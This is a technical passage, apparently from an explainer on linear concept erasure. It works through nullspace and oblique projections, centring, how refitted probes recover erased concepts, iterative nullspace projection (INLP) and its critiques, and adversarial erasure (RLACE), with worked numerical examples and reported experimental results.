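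We can choose u so that the projection leaves particular other probes unchanged. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, define ideal erasure as setting one concept's score to zero while keeping the scores of all the others in a list. If the scores are dot products, P_u achieves this when u is perpendicular to every other concept's vector but not to w. Such a u exists only if w is not a weighted sum of the other vectors. In the last row of the table, u = (1, −1) is perpendicular to v = (1, 1), so the second probe still gives 7, but the activation moves about three times as far as under the orthogonal projection. Canizales and colleagues instead measure scores by cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the vectors' lengths, so changing the activation's length can change the other scores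 even when their dot products stay the same. They acknowledge that practical methods may alter the other scores.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) applies a similar idea to labels instead of a list of probes. Its oblique projection removes the activations' covariance with the concept while preserving their covariance with the main task's labels.

### Centring

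The formulas so far project the raw activation. The alternative is to project its deviation from the average activation μ and then add μ back:

μ + P(x − μ) = Px + (I − P)μ.

The last term is the same for every x, so centring shifts all the edited activations by the same amount. The old probe's score is still constant, but it is now w·μ + b, the score of the average activation, instead of b. A refitted probe can adjust its bias to offset the shift, so centring makes no difference to what linear probes can recover.

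Centring on the mean μ can greatly reduce how much the edit disturbs the network. If w has length 1, the orthogonal projection moves an activation by |w·x| without centring and by |w·(x − μ)| with it. Suppose w·x has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. The mean squared movement is then 37 without centring and 1 with it. *LEACE* proves that adding (I − P)μ is the best constant correction by this measure. Karvonen and Marks used a similar edit, but it centres on the midpoint between the groups, which differs from the overall mean when one group is larger.

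### More than two classes

With K classes, we start from the weight matrix with its average row subtracted, as before, and drop one row, which the others determine. Call the result R and assume that its K − 1 rows are linearly independent. The *row space* is the set of all weighted sums of these rows, and the null space is the set of vectors perpendicular to all of them. Their dimensions, K − 1 and d − K + 1, add up to d. The orthogonal projection onto the null space is

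P = I − Rᵀ(RRᵀ)⁻¹R,

and the general one is I − U(RU)⁻¹R, where the K − 1 columns of U span the deleted directions and RU must be invertible. Either way, the probe assigns the same probabilities to every input.

Projecting the rows away one at a time generally fails to set all their scores to zero. Take the rows (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) and the activation (3, 4, 5). Projecting onto the null space of (1, 0, 0) gives (0, 4, 5). Projecting that onto the null space of (1, 1, 0) gives (−2, 2, 5), so the first row's score is now −2. The joint formula gives (0, 0, 5), for which both scores are zero. Projecting one row at a time works when the rows are perpendicular to each other.

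### Projecting onto the null space and projecting it out

Projecting *onto* the null space means applying P, which in the orthogonal case removes the activation's component along w. Projecting the null space *out* means applying I − P = wwᵀ/(wᵀw), which keeps only that component. For a 768-dimensional activation, the first operation keeps 767 dimensions and the second keeps one. If w = (2, 1), for example, P maps the activation (3, 4) to (−1, 2), and I − P maps it to (4, 2). The probe's dot product with the activation is 10 before projection, 0 after applying P, and 10 after applying I − P, so projecting the null space out doesn't change the probe's output.

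In *Cleaning the Null Space*, Xu, Cao and colleagues (2017) project out the null space of the main task's predictor, not that of a probe for the confidential attribute, to protect privacy. Anything in that null space is useless to the main predictor but might help someone else infer what the client wants to hide.

*Enhancing the Privacy of Predictors* (Xu, Shah and colleagues, 2017), a short companion paper, gives an example in which the desired quantity is x₁ − x₂ and the confidential one is x₁ + 2x₂. Cleaning sends both (3, 1) and (4, 2) to (1, −1). The desired quantity is 2 for both points before and after cleaning. The confidential values were 5 and 8, and nobody can tell from the cleaned point which of the two it had. The protection is incomplete, however. On cleaned data, x₁ + 2x₂ always equals −½ times the desired quantity, so any statistical link between the two quantities survives.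 Ravfogel and colleagues likewise point out that if the main classifier relies on gender, cleaning its null space leaves that gender information in place.

The practical version also removes directions that matter a little to the main task, up to a set error limit. Xu and colleagues tested it on a dataset with six labels, treating one as desired and five as confidential. They counted a case as completely private if an adversary's prediction was worse than one based on the average input. This was true in 81.8% of cases when the adversary used a predictor trained on the original data, and in 51.0% when the adversary trained a new predictor on data cleaned in the same way.

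## Whether silencing one probe stops other linear probes

Projecting activations onto a probe's null space makes that probe give the same output for every input. For most trained probes, though, another linear probe, possibly one that nobody has trained yet, can still detect the concept after the projection. The angle between the original probe's weights and the difference between the class means determines how much of that difference remains.

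### The missing premise

The argument for removal usually goes like this:

1. A linear probe with weights w predicts the concept from the activations.
2. After the projection P, w·Px = 0 for every activation x.
3. Therefore no linear probe can predict the concept from the projected activations.

We can check premise 1 on held-out data, and premise 2 is algebra. Both are about one weight vector, but the conclusion is about all of them. The argument therefore also needs the premise that any weights which predict the concept do so only through w·x. Training a probe doesn't test this, because finding one vector that works is no reason to think that the others fail.

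After an orthogonal projection onto the null space of the original probe w, a second probe v acts on the original activations like v′, the part of v perpendicular to w. Silencing w therefore stops all other linear probes only if every vector perpendicular to w is useless for predicting the concept. For BERT's activations, these vectors form a 767-dimensional space, and the original probe's accuracy is not evidence about any of them.

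### What happens to the class means

Let δ be the difference between the average activations of the two classes. Since P is linear, the averages of the projected classes differ by

Pδ = δ − (w·δ / w·w)w.

The projection subtracts a multiple of w from δ, so Pδ is zero only if δ is itself a multiple of w. If θ is the angle between w and δ, Pδ has length ‖δ‖ sin θ. Projecting out a probe 10 degrees away from the mean difference δ leaves 17% of δ's length, and projecting out one 45 degrees away leaves 71%.

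If Pδ is nonzero, a new probe can use it as its weights. The average scores of the two classes then differ by Pδ·Pδ, which is positive, so the score correlates with the label and a least-squares fit has a lower error than a constant guess. *LEACE* proves the converse, that if the class means are equal, no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. So for a concept with two values, the orthogonal projection stops all linear probes only when w is parallel to δ.

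The length of Pδ alone doesn't determine the new probe's accuracy, which also depends on the noise in the remaining directions.

### Why trained probes tilt away from the mean difference

Suppose that the two classes are equally common and that both have normal distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ. A probe's average scores for the classes differ by w·δ, and within each class its scores have a standard deviation of √(wᵀΣw). With the best threshold, its accuracy is

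Φ(w·δ / 2√(wᵀΣw)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The best probe makes the gap between the averages as large as possible relative to the spread. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero shows that Σw must be a multiple of δ, so w is proportional to Σ⁻¹δ. This is the solution of *linear discriminant analysis*, and under these assumptions logistic regression approaches the same direction as the training set grows.

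The best w is parallel to δ only if Σδ is a multiple of δ, as it is when the noise is uncorrelated and equally strong in every direction. Otherwise, tilting w away from δ can make the probe more accurate, because it reduces the spread by a larger proportion than the gap.

For example, let the class means be (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and within each class let both coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The first coordinate by itself gives an accuracy of Φ(1), or 84%. The second is useless by itself because it has the same distribution in both classes, but we can use it to predict much of the noise in the first and subtract it. The resulting score, x₁ − 0.8x₂, still averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, but its standard deviation is only 0.6, so its accuracy is Φ(1/0.6), or 95%. Multiplying the score by five gives the weights w = (5, −4), which are 39 degrees away from δ.

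The orthogonal projection onto the null space of w moves every activation onto the line of multiples of (4, 5). Position on this line depends on 4x₁ + 5x₂, which averages +4 in one class and −4 in the other, with a variance of 16 + 25 + 2 × 20 × 0.8 = 73 within each class. A refitted probe therefore has an accuracy of Φ(4/√73), or 68%. The projection changes the mean difference from (2, 0) to about (0.78, 0.98), which is 62% as long, and creates a class difference in the second coordinate.

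Here is how that edit compares with two others, both of which delete the direction of the mean difference.

| Edit | (x₁, x₂) moves to | Original probe's score | Refitted probe's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (x₁, x₂) | 95% accurate | 95% |
| Delete (5, −4), landing on the probe's null space | a multiple of (4, 5) | constant | 68% |
| Delete (1, 0), landing on the probe's null space | (0.8x₂, x₂) | constant | 50% |
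| Delete (1, 0), landing on the second axis | (0, x₂) | varies, but not with the class | 50% |

As in the earlier example with a noise coordinate, both edits silence the original probe by moving activations onto the same line, but only the oblique edit also stops new linear probes from detecting the concept.

### When the probe's score holds all the information

Strengthening the argument's first premise does not necessarily save it. Even if the probe's score contains all the information in the activation about the class, deleting the score may not delete the concept.

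The Gaussian example satisfies this stronger premise. The log-odds of one class over the other depend on x only through 5x₁ − 4x₂, so once we know the probe's score, the rest of the activation adds no information about the class. A refitted probe still reaches 68% accuracy after the projection.

This happens because the orthogonal projection leaves behind a quantity, 4x₁ + 5x₂, that has a correlation of 0.28 with the probe's score within each class. This quantity adds nothing when the score is available, but it serves as a noisy substitute once the score is removed. The oblique projection to (0.8x₂, x₂) keeps only the second coordinate, which is uncorrelated with the score within each class, so it leaves nothing for another linear probe to use.

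Two probes with perpendicular weight vectors can produce correlated scores, because the correlation depends on the data and not just on the inner product that defines perpendicularity.

### Filters and patterns in brain imaging

Neuroscientists met the same problem when interpreting classifiers trained on brain recordings. *Parameter interpretation, regularization and source localization in multivariate linear models* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes *extraction filters*, the classifier weights that specify how to extract a signal from the measurements, from *activation patterns*, which specify how the signal appears in them. A filter depends on the noise as well as the signal, so it can give a large weight to a channel that contains only noise, and little or no weight to one that contains the signal.

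*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, the longer paper by the same group, illustrates this with two normally distributed classes and two measurement channels. Only the first channel's mean differs between the classes, but the classifier gives the second channel the larger weight. If the second channel has variance s² and its covariance with the first is c, the formula w ∝ Σ⁻¹δ makes w proportional to (s², −c), so the second weight is larger in magnitude whenever |c| exceeds s². This happens when the second channel contains a faint copy of the first channel's noise, which the classifier must amplify to cancel the original.

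The distinction between filters and patterns matters for removal because orthogonal projection removes each activation's component along the filter w, not along the pattern. The covariance correction described earlier converts w into the pattern Σw. In the Gaussian example, Σw = (1.8, 0), which lies along the mean difference. Subtracting the multiple of the pattern that puts each activation in the filter's null space gives the edit in the third row of the table.

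### Evidence of tilt in language models

A comparison of classifiers suggests that probes on language models tilt in this way for some concepts. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) tested 17 concepts, such as negation, sentiment and deception, in six models. For each concept in each model, Henry computed the mean difference and fitted a logistic regression on the same training texts at the same layer. On held-out texts, the AUROC (the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one) averaged 0.998 for logistic regression and 0.965 for the mean difference.

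If two weight vectors point in the same direction, they rank all examples identically and have the same AUROC, so a difference in AUROC proves that they point in different directions. Logistic regression added only 0.002 to the AUROC in the 54 combinations where the mean difference reached 0.99, but 0.119 in the 22 where the mean difference scored below 0.95. The large gaps occurred mainly for deception, threat severity, causation and authorization. Linear discriminant analysis, which corrects the mean difference for correlated noise, averaged 0.997, almost the same as logistic regression.

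We can't infer from a small gap that the vectors are nearly parallel, because many different directions work equally well when accuracy is near its maximum. Besides correlated noise, the fitting procedure could also cause tilt. Henry had 400 training examples and activations with at least 2,048 dimensions, so many weight vectors could separate the training examples perfectly. The procedure's penalty and starting point partly determine which one it returns.

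### A label stored twice

Jiang illustrates the gap with a noiseless example. Let a label y, which is −1 or +1, be stored twice, so that the activation is (y, y). A probe with weights (1, 0) reads the label perfectly. Projecting onto this probe's null space gives (0, y), and a refitted probe reads the second copy perfectly. A probe with weights (1, 1) also reads the label perfectly, but projecting onto its null space gives (0, 0) for both labels. The difference between the class means, δ, is (2, 2), so only the second probe's weights are parallel to it. A single projection can therefore remove a label that is stored redundantly, but the original probe's accuracy can't be used to predict whether it will.

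The usual penalty on squared weights would favour (1, 1), because splitting a given total weight equally between the copies gives the shortest vector. This helps only if the copies have the same scale. If the activation is (y, 0.1y) and we standardise it before training, both coordinates become y, so the penalised probe gives them equal weights. In the original units those weights are proportional to (1, 10), which is not parallel to δ = (2, 0.2). The orthogonal projection then moves (y, 0.1y) to about (0.98y, −0.10y), and a new probe can still predict the label perfectly.

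Even uncorrelated noise can have a similar effect. Let both coordinates equal y plus independent normal noise, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3. The best probe has weights proportional to (9, 1), because the first coordinate is less noisy. After orthogonal projection onto its null space, a refitted probe still scores 99.8%. A probe with weights (1, 1) is also right essentially every time, but it is much better for removal, because projecting onto its null space leaves only the difference between the two noise terms, which carries no information about the label.

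### Refitting probes in trained networks

Jiang used networks trained on three tasks to test whether refitted probes recover. In the parity task described earlier, the network tracks whether the count of ones is odd or even. In the permutation task, it reads a sequence of rearrangements of three objects and tracks their combined effect, which has six possible values. In the bracket task, it tracks how deeply the current position is nested, from 0 to 10.

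For each task, Jiang trained five architectures with four random seeds each, for a total of 60 runs across all tasks. The models all had four layers and 128-dimensional activations, and they covered a transformer, Mamba, Mamba-2, and two older recurrent networks, the LSTM and the GRU. Jiang fitted a logistic-regression probe at the first layer where the answer became readable, removed the probe's direction by orthogonal projection, and fitted a new probe to the edited activations in the same way. Each sequence was entirely in either the training set or the test set, so no probe trained on other positions of a test sequence.

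The refitted probes did about as well as the originals. For the transformer on the bracket task, accuracy was 1.000 both before the deletion and after refitting. For Mamba on the parity task, it was 0.987 before and 0.988 after. In 58 of the 60 runs, the refitted probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. Both exceptions were Mamba runs on the parity task, and only one showed a substantial drop.

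The number 58 combines two kinds of evidence. Parity has two classes, so deleting one direction silences the original probe completely, and 18 of the 20 parity runs stayed within 0.02. The other tasks have 6 and 11 classes, so their probes use up to 5 and 10 independent directions, respectively. Deleting one of these leaves the original probe partly working, so a new probe's success is less surprising. Refitted probes on these tasks still recovered their accuracy after Jiang deleted the original probe's entire row space, which is the more relevant result.

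Memorisation is unlikely to explain the high scores. Jiang also trained control probes on labels shuffled across sequences, and they were about as accurate as guessing from position alone. On parity, for example, the control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%.

The refits show that enough information remained after the deletion for a linear probe to recover almost the same accuracy. They don't establish Jiang's stronger conclusion that the deletion "removed no information", because a probe's accuracy can stay near 100% while its margin for error shrinks. In the example of the two noisy copies, the best probe's average scores for the two classes are 21 standard deviations apart before the projection and only 5.9 afterwards, yet accuracy falls by just 0.2 percentage points.

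The near-perfect recovery may also be partly due to the choice of tasks. Jiang trained the networks to output the same quantity that the probes read, and a simple rule determined the correct answer from the input. We expect such a network to encode the answer with little noise, so even a small remnant of δ could support an accurate probe. For a concept like politeness, which is noisier and harder to define, a refitted probe might recover only part of its accuracy, as in the Gaussian example. Jiang also trained the probes on standardised activations, which may have contributed to the recovery because converting the weights back can tilt them further from δ.

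### Deleting the mean difference instead

Henry's main deletion experiment appears to contradict Jiang's result. It covered the same 17 concepts in 29 models with up to 14 billion parameters, using about 250 pairs of passages per concept. The passages in each pair had the same topic, but only one expressed the concept. Deleting a single direction for the concept reduced a measure called *separation* by an average of 66.3%, while deleting a random direction reduced it by 0.07%. These averages come from 472 combinations of model and concept, after Henry excluded 21 in which the deletion did not reduce separation. In all 472, deleting the concept's direction had a larger effect than deleting any of ten random ones. The first version of the paper, from May 2026, reported average reductions of 45.6% and 0.24% from 111 combinations.

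However, Henry deleted the mean difference δ, whereas Jiang deleted the weights of a trained probe. Setting w = δ in the formula for the projected mean difference gives δ − δ = 0, so Henry's deletion makes the class means equal at the edited layer for the texts used to compute δ, whatever the model or concept. Linear probes should fail when the class means are equal, so Henry's result is compatible with the recovery that Jiang found.

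Henry's measure also differs from a refitted probe's accuracy. Separation is defined as

S = ‖δ‖ / √(½(tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋)),

where Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariance matrices of the two classes and tr adds up the variances of all the coordinates. The measure therefore uses the whole activation, not just its component along the deleted direction. The May version said that Henry had measured it at the edited layer, but the second version corrects this to the model's final layer. So the 66.3% describes how much closer together the two average activations were at the end of the network, after an edit that was often made earlier. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), a companion paper by Henry, describes evidence of this type as "geometric, not yet behavioral".

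A new probe can recover a concept perfectly even after projection greatly reduces the separation between classes. Suppose the activation is (y, y, n), where y is the label (±1) and n is unrelated noise with variance 1, and the original probe's weights are (1.01, 0.99, 0). Orthogonal projection onto the probe's null space shrinks the distance between the class means from 2.83 to 0.028 and leaves the noise unchanged, so separation falls by 99%. But the first two coordinates are now about −0.01y and 0.01y, so a refitted probe can recover y from them without error.

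Deleting a direction can also increase separation, as it did for 12 of the 17 concepts in the smallest GPT-2 model. Deletion can't add information about a concept to the activations being edited, and Henry has not identified what caused the increase.

The comparison with random directions shows that the effect is specific to the deleted direction, but this is an easy test to pass. A random direction's average squared overlap with any fixed direction is only 1/d, so deleting it should have almost no effect in a wide network. The May version used the ratio between the two effects as a measure of how precisely a model encodes a concept. Henry has since withdrawn that interpretation because the arithmetic alone roughly doubles the ratio when a model's width doubles. The control also doesn't test whether a new probe could find the concept along some third direction.

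Another of Henry's companion studies, *Geometric Evolution Maps*, comes closest to a refit test. It measured how well the concept could be decoded from held-out texts after the deletion. The score fell from 0.995 to 0.64 in GPT-2 but stayed at about 0.95 in Gemma-2-2B. The paper does not specify whether the probe was refitted after the deletion. If it was, the fall in GPT-2 is far larger than the changes Jiang found after deleting one direction, which were at most 0.02 in 18 of the 20 parity runs. We would expect a larger fall when the deleted direction is the mean difference.

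Henry attributes the failure in Gemma to a poor estimate of the mean difference. When Henry split the passages for each concept in half and computed δ separately from each half, the two estimates had an average cosine similarity of 0.76 in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.97 in seven other models. If the errors in the two halves are independent, each estimate has a cosine similarity of about √0.76 ≈ 0.87 with the true mean difference. Projecting out the estimated direction then leaves √(1 − 0.76), or 49%, of the true difference's length. The same calculation gives 17% for the other seven models.

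## Repeating the projection until new probes fail

After one projection, a refitted probe can often still read the concept. We can then project onto the new probe's null space as well, and repeat until new probes fail. Ravfogel and colleagues introduced this procedure in 2020 as *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP). It can reduce linear probes to chance accuracy, but it often deletes many more directions than necessary, including some required for other tasks.

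### The algorithm

To run INLP, a researcher collects activations with labels for the concept and then:

1. trains a linear probe on the activations;
2. tests the probe on held-out examples, and stops if it does no better than always guessing the most common class;
3. otherwise projects the activations onto the probe's null space and returns to step 1 with the projected activations.

The output is a single matrix P, the product of all the projections, which also works on new activations. Ravfogel and colleagues set the number of rounds in advance. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) instead stops when the probes are consistently only as accurate as always guessing the most common class, and treats this as a sign that no linear information remains.

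That inference can fail when the classes are unequal in size. Suppose 90% of examples belong to one class, and a probe's scores are normally distributed within each class, with standard deviation 1 and means 1 apart. The best threshold gives an accuracy of 90.1%, barely above the 90% from always guessing the common class. Yet a random example from the rare class scores higher than a random example from the common class 76% of the time.

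INLP can also destroy other information when it removes a concept. In the earlier Gaussian example with correlated noise, the first round leaves every activation on a single line, where a new probe is 68% accurate. The second round deletes that line too, so every activation becomes (0, 0) and no information remains about the concept or anything else. Deleting the mean-difference direction instead would have made linear probes fail after one round and kept the second coordinate.

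### Why the rounds combine into one projection

Projecting onto several null spaces one after another can reintroduce a component along an earlier probe's weight vector, unless the weight vectors are perpendicular. INLP avoids this because it trains each new probe on activations that have no component along the earlier weight vectors.

Let w₁ be the first probe's weights, scaled to length 1, and let w₂ be the weights of a probe trained on the projected activations. The loss on each example depends on w₂ only through the dot product of w₂ and the projected activation, so the gradient is a multiple of that activation. If training starts from zero and follows these gradients, w₂ is always a weighted sum of projected activations. All of them are perpendicular to w₁, so w₂ is too. A penalty on squared weights also makes w₂ perpendicular to w₁, from any starting point, because a component of w₂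 along w₁ would add to the penalty without changing any score.

Now scale w₂ to length 1 as well and multiply the two projections:

(I − w₂w₂ᵀ)(I − w₁w₁ᵀ) = I − w₁w₁ᵀ − w₂w₂ᵀ + w₂(w₂·w₁)w₁ᵀ.

The last term vanishes because w₂·w₁ = 0. What remains is the same in either order, and it sends every activation to a vector that both probes score as zero, apart from their biases. It leaves vectors that already have this property unchanged, so it is the orthogonal projection onto the intersection of the two null spaces. After n rounds, the same argument gives

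P = I − w₁w₁ᵀ − … − wₙwₙᵀ.

Each round with a two-class probe therefore removes exactly one dimension, so n rounds leave d − n dimensions. A probe with K rows of weights can remove up to K dimensions per round.

Rounding errors build up when a computer multiplies many projections, and not every training procedure gives perpendicular weights. The INLP code therefore adds up the matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ and projects onto the null space of the sum, S. Every vector x in that null space has a dot product of zero with every probe, because xᵀSx = (w₁·x)² + … + (wₙ·x)², and a sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero.

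### Results on word vectors

Ravfogel and colleagues first tested INLP on GloVe, a set of 300-dimensional word embeddings. They labelled words by their position along the vector from *she* to *he*, taking the 7,500 most male-leaning, the 7,500 most female-leaning and 7,500 neutral ones. A linear classifier at first separated the male-leaning words from the female-leaning ones with 100% accuracy, as expected, because a linear functional had produced the labels. After 35 rounds of INLP, a linear classifier scored 49.3%, although a nonlinear one still scored 85.0%.

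They also compared learned directions with hand-picked ones like those Bolukbasi and colleagues used. Ten rounds of INLP reduced linear accuracy to 54.4%, while removing the differences between ten word pairs such as *woman* and *man* left it at 80.7%. The comparison may favor INLP, because its probes had three classes and ten rounds could have removed as many as 30 dimensions.

The edit also reduced the match between the words' gender labels and a division of the words into two clusters, from perfect to 0.31% on a scale where 100% is perfect. This is a large improvement on the older edit, after which Gonen and Goldberg found that clusters still mostly matched gender.

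But much of the gender similarity among neighbouring words remained. For each profession in a list, Ravfogel and colleagues counted how many of its 100 nearest neighbours had originally leaned towards one gender. The correlation between this count and the profession's own original leaning was 0.852 before the edit and 0.734 after it. They note that *chemist*, for example, may stay close to other scientific words that used to lean male because they are all about science.

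Repeated projection had mixed effects on other meanings. Agreement with human judgements of word similarity improved on all four tests, for example from a correlation of 0.373 to 0.489 on SimLex-999. Ravfogel and colleagues found this surprising, since a projection can only lose information, and suggested that gender had been distorting the similarities. However, the nearest neighbour of *Robert* changed from *Richard* to *Pattinson*, and that of *Sophia* from *Anna* to *Hagia*. Most English first names are strongly gendered, so deleting directions that predict gender also weakens the similarity between first names.

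### Results on biographies

A larger experiment used 393,423 short biographies from the web, each labelled with a gender and one of 28 professions. Ravfogel and colleagues represented each biography by a 768-dimensional activation from BERT's last layer and ran INLP with 300 linear support vector machines trained to predict gender. Each machine could remove at most one dimension, so at least 468 remained. They then trained a classifier to predict the profession from the projected activations.

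To measure fairness, they compared how often the classifier correctly identified each profession for the men and for the women in it. With INLP, the root-mean-square difference between the genders over all professions fell from 0.184 to 0.095. The correlation between the difference in each profession and the proportion of women in it fell from 0.883 to 0.470. However, the classifier's accuracy also fell, from 80.9% to 75.2%.

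INLP can reduce task accuracy much more when the concept and the task are correlated. In an experiment on tweets, the task was to predict positive or negative sentiment, and the concept was whether the author wrote in African American or Standard American English, as a proxy for race. When each dialect made up half of the positive tweets, INLP reduced sentiment accuracy from 76% to 75%. When one dialect made up 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%, while the gap between the groups narrowed from 0.45 to 0.15.

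Some of that fall is desirable, because the original classifier could gain accuracy by guessing sentiment from dialect. But accuracy was 76% on the balanced tweets, where dialect didn't help, so a result of 67% suggests that information about sentiment was missing too. Either INLP deleted it, or the network had learned less about sentiment because dialect offered a shortcut.

### Why a probe uses features of something else

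Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that INLP does delete such information, and would even under ideal conditions. They assume that the activation splits into separate coordinates for the concept and the task, and that a linear probe can classify every example correctly from the concept coordinates alone. Their lemma shows that the probe can still use the task coordinates, even though they cannot improve its accuracy.

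The lemma is about *maximum-margin* probes, which maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training examples. Unpenalised logistic regression approaches the same solution if training continues indefinitely on separable data.

Take the best probe that uses only concept coordinates, with weights w of length 1, no bias and margin M. Let y be the concept label, +1 or −1, and let v be a unit vector in the task coordinates. If we tilt the weights from w towards v by a small angle φ, the distance of a nearest example from the boundary changes from M to

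M cos φ + y(v·x) sin φ.

Suppose the task coordinates also indicate the concept for all these nearest examples, so that some choice of v makes y(v·x) positive for every one of them. The first term then falls by only about Mφ²/2, while the second grows in proportion to φ, so for a small enough angle the gain outweighs the loss. The other examples start more than M from the boundary, and a slight tilt can't bring any of them within M. The tilted probe therefore has a larger margin, so a maximum-margin probe must give some weight to the task coordinates.

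In the Gaussian example, the probe tilted because tilting made it more accurate, but here it tilts even though its accuracy is already perfect. The condition is easy to meet because it involves only the few examples nearest the boundary.

### How the projection mixes gender with profession

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a two-dimensional activation that has one coordinate for profession and one for gender. A fair profession classifier uses only the profession coordinate. The gender probe should use only the gender coordinate, but it also gives some weight to the profession coordinate, so projecting onto its null space changes both. This can flip the sign of someone's profession coordinate, and the fair classifier then makes an error that depends on gender.

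Six people are enough to reproduce this. In the table, the first coordinate is positive for nurses and negative for surgeons, and the second is positive for women and negative for men. Two of the three nurses are women and two of the three surgeons are men.

| Person | Before | After one projection | Classified as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nurse, woman | (3, 1) | (1, −1) | nurse |
| Nurse, woman | (1, 5) | (−2, 2) | surgeon |
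| Nurse, man | (1, −5) | (3, −3) | nurse |
| Surgeon, woman | (−1, 5) | (−3, 3) | surgeon |
| Surgeon, man | (−1, −5) | (2, −2) | nurse |
| Surgeon, man | (−3, −1) | (−1, 1) | surgeon |

A probe that uses only the gender coordinate has a margin of 1. The maximum-margin probe has weights proportional to (1, 1) and a margin of 2.83, because the two people nearest the gender boundary, at (3, 1) and (−3, −1), have professions typical of their gender. After projection onto the maximum-margin probe's null space, the profession classifier mislabels two of the six people. Before the projection, the nurses at (1, 5) and (1, −5) differed only in their gender coordinate, but the classifier now labels the woman a surgeon and the man a nurse.

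Gender also remains largely readable, because a threshold on the first coordinate now identifies it for five of the six. INLP therefore runs another round, which deletes the only remaining dimension and all the information about profession with it.

Kumar and colleagues' theorem generalises both steps. If the probe gives weight to both the concept and task coordinates, the first projection makes each depend on the other, and later projections can't reverse this because a projection has no inverse. If the probe gives weight only to the task coordinates, which they consider very unlikely, the projection damages the task coordinates and leaves the concept coordinates unchanged. Each further round shortens the activation as long as the activation has some component along the new direction, so enough rounds can reduce it to zero. Any procedure that keeps deleting directions can do this, and how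 much it matters for INLP depends on how soon INLP stops.

### Experiments on classifiers that ignore the concept

To test the theorem, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers only on examples where the concept had a single value, so the classifiers had no opportunity to learn it. Ideally, removing the concept should not affect such a classifier. They then ran INLP on data in which the task and concept labels agreed in anywhere from 50% of examples (no correlation) to nearly all of them.

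One task used sentence pairs from MultiNLI. The classifier, based on the language model RoBERTa, had to judge whether the second sentence contradicted the first, and the concept was the presence of a negation word such as *never*. INLP eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing at every level of correlation except zero. On two tasks with tweets, accuracy fell below 60% whenever the labels were correlated.

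Kumar and colleagues also created artificial sentences in which the task was to detect number words and the concept was sentence length, which they could change directly to measure its effect on the classifier's output. When the task and concept labels agreed 80% of the time, task accuracy began to drop after six or seven rounds of INLP. By then, changing the length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, although the original classifier had ignored length. Stopping INLP as soon as task accuracy fell would therefore have produced a classifier that depended more on the concept than the original did. They add that a drop in task accuracy after INLP is poor evidence that a model was using the concept, an inference that amnesic probing relies on.

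In the experiments on real text, the activations did not shrink to zero, although the theorem had suggested they might. Kumar and colleagues think INLP left some features in place because they were unrelated to the concept.

### How much of the damage is avoidable

In these experiments the profession or sentiment classifier stayed frozen, but Ravfogel and colleagues recommend retraining its last layer after the projection. Kumar and colleagues also tried retraining it after every round. This reduced the damage, but accuracy still fell by more than 20% on the artificial sentences, MultiNLI and one of the tweet tasks when the labels agreed in over 80% of examples. On the artificial sentences with 80% agreement, changing the length still altered the prediction by about 10 percentage points when accuracy first dropped.

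A more fundamental reply is that Ravfogel and colleagues want nobody to be able to predict the concept from the activation, while Kumar and colleagues want to delete only the features that would change if the concept changed. When task and concept are correlated, the task's own features predict the concept, so an edit can't fully prevent that prediction without changing them. This seems to explain much of the MultiNLI result. When the labels were uncorrelated, probes on the RoBERTa activations detected negation only at chance. In the correlated data they were therefore probably detecting the contradiction label, which INLP deleted, as its objective requires.

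This reply doesn't answer the result on artificial sentences, where the activations did contain features for length and INLP made the classifier depend on them. Anyone who wants a classifier to ignore a concept would count that as a failure under either aim.

INLP has an option that addresses the correlation. In each round, the researcher picks one task class at random, such as nurses, and trains the gender probe only on examples from that class. Because these examples all share a profession, the probe can't use differences between professions to predict gender. Ravfogel and colleagues proposed this mainly to remove gender information that remains within professions, but it should also reduce the tilt.

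In the six-person example, a maximum-margin probe trained only on the nurses has weights proportional to (1, 3), which puts it 18 degrees from the gender axis instead of 45. But the projection still moves the nurse at (1, 5) to a profession coordinate of −0.6, so the classifier still classifies her as a surgeon. Among the three nurses, the profession coordinate is still correlated with gender.

Results on real data are similar. Ravfogel and colleagues used the within-class option for both the biographies and the tweets, but sentiment accuracy still fell to 67% in the most imbalanced setting. Another option is to balance the data before training the probes. In the MultiNLI experiment, the classifier still worked after INLP when the labels were uncorrelated, but on the artificial sentences, uncorrelated labels only delayed the collapse.

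### Replacing the rounds with a game

Some of the damage comes simply from removing too many directions. INLP is greedy: in each round it deletes the weights of the probe that predicts best at that moment, without asking which deletion would most hinder the next probe. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, optimise for the latter. They set up a game in which one player chooses a projection P that deletes k dimensions, and the other chooses a probe's weights θ:

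min over θ, max over P, of Σ ℓ(yₙ, θ·Pxₙ).

Here ℓ is the loss on each example. The probe is chosen to minimize the total loss, and the projection is chosen to maximize it. The researcher fixes k in advance, ideally at the smallest value that leaves the probe no better than a constant guess.

For least-squares regression on centred data, removing the direction Xᵀy, the covariance between the activations and the label, solves the game exactly with k = 1. For two classes, this is the direction of the difference between the class means. INLP's first probe is (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, which generally points in a different direction because it corrects for correlated noise. This difference in direction is why INLP needs extra rounds and why a refitted probe can recover after one projection. INLP would find the optimal solution if each round chose the direction with the greatest covariance with the label.

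They derive no such formula for logistic regression, so they use gradient steps. The average of two projections is generally not a projection, which makes the set of allowed projections awkward to search. Their method, RLACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure), expands the set to include all such averages, which are the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to a fixed total. The algorithm alternates between improving the probe and improving the matrix, then converts the final matrix into a projection.

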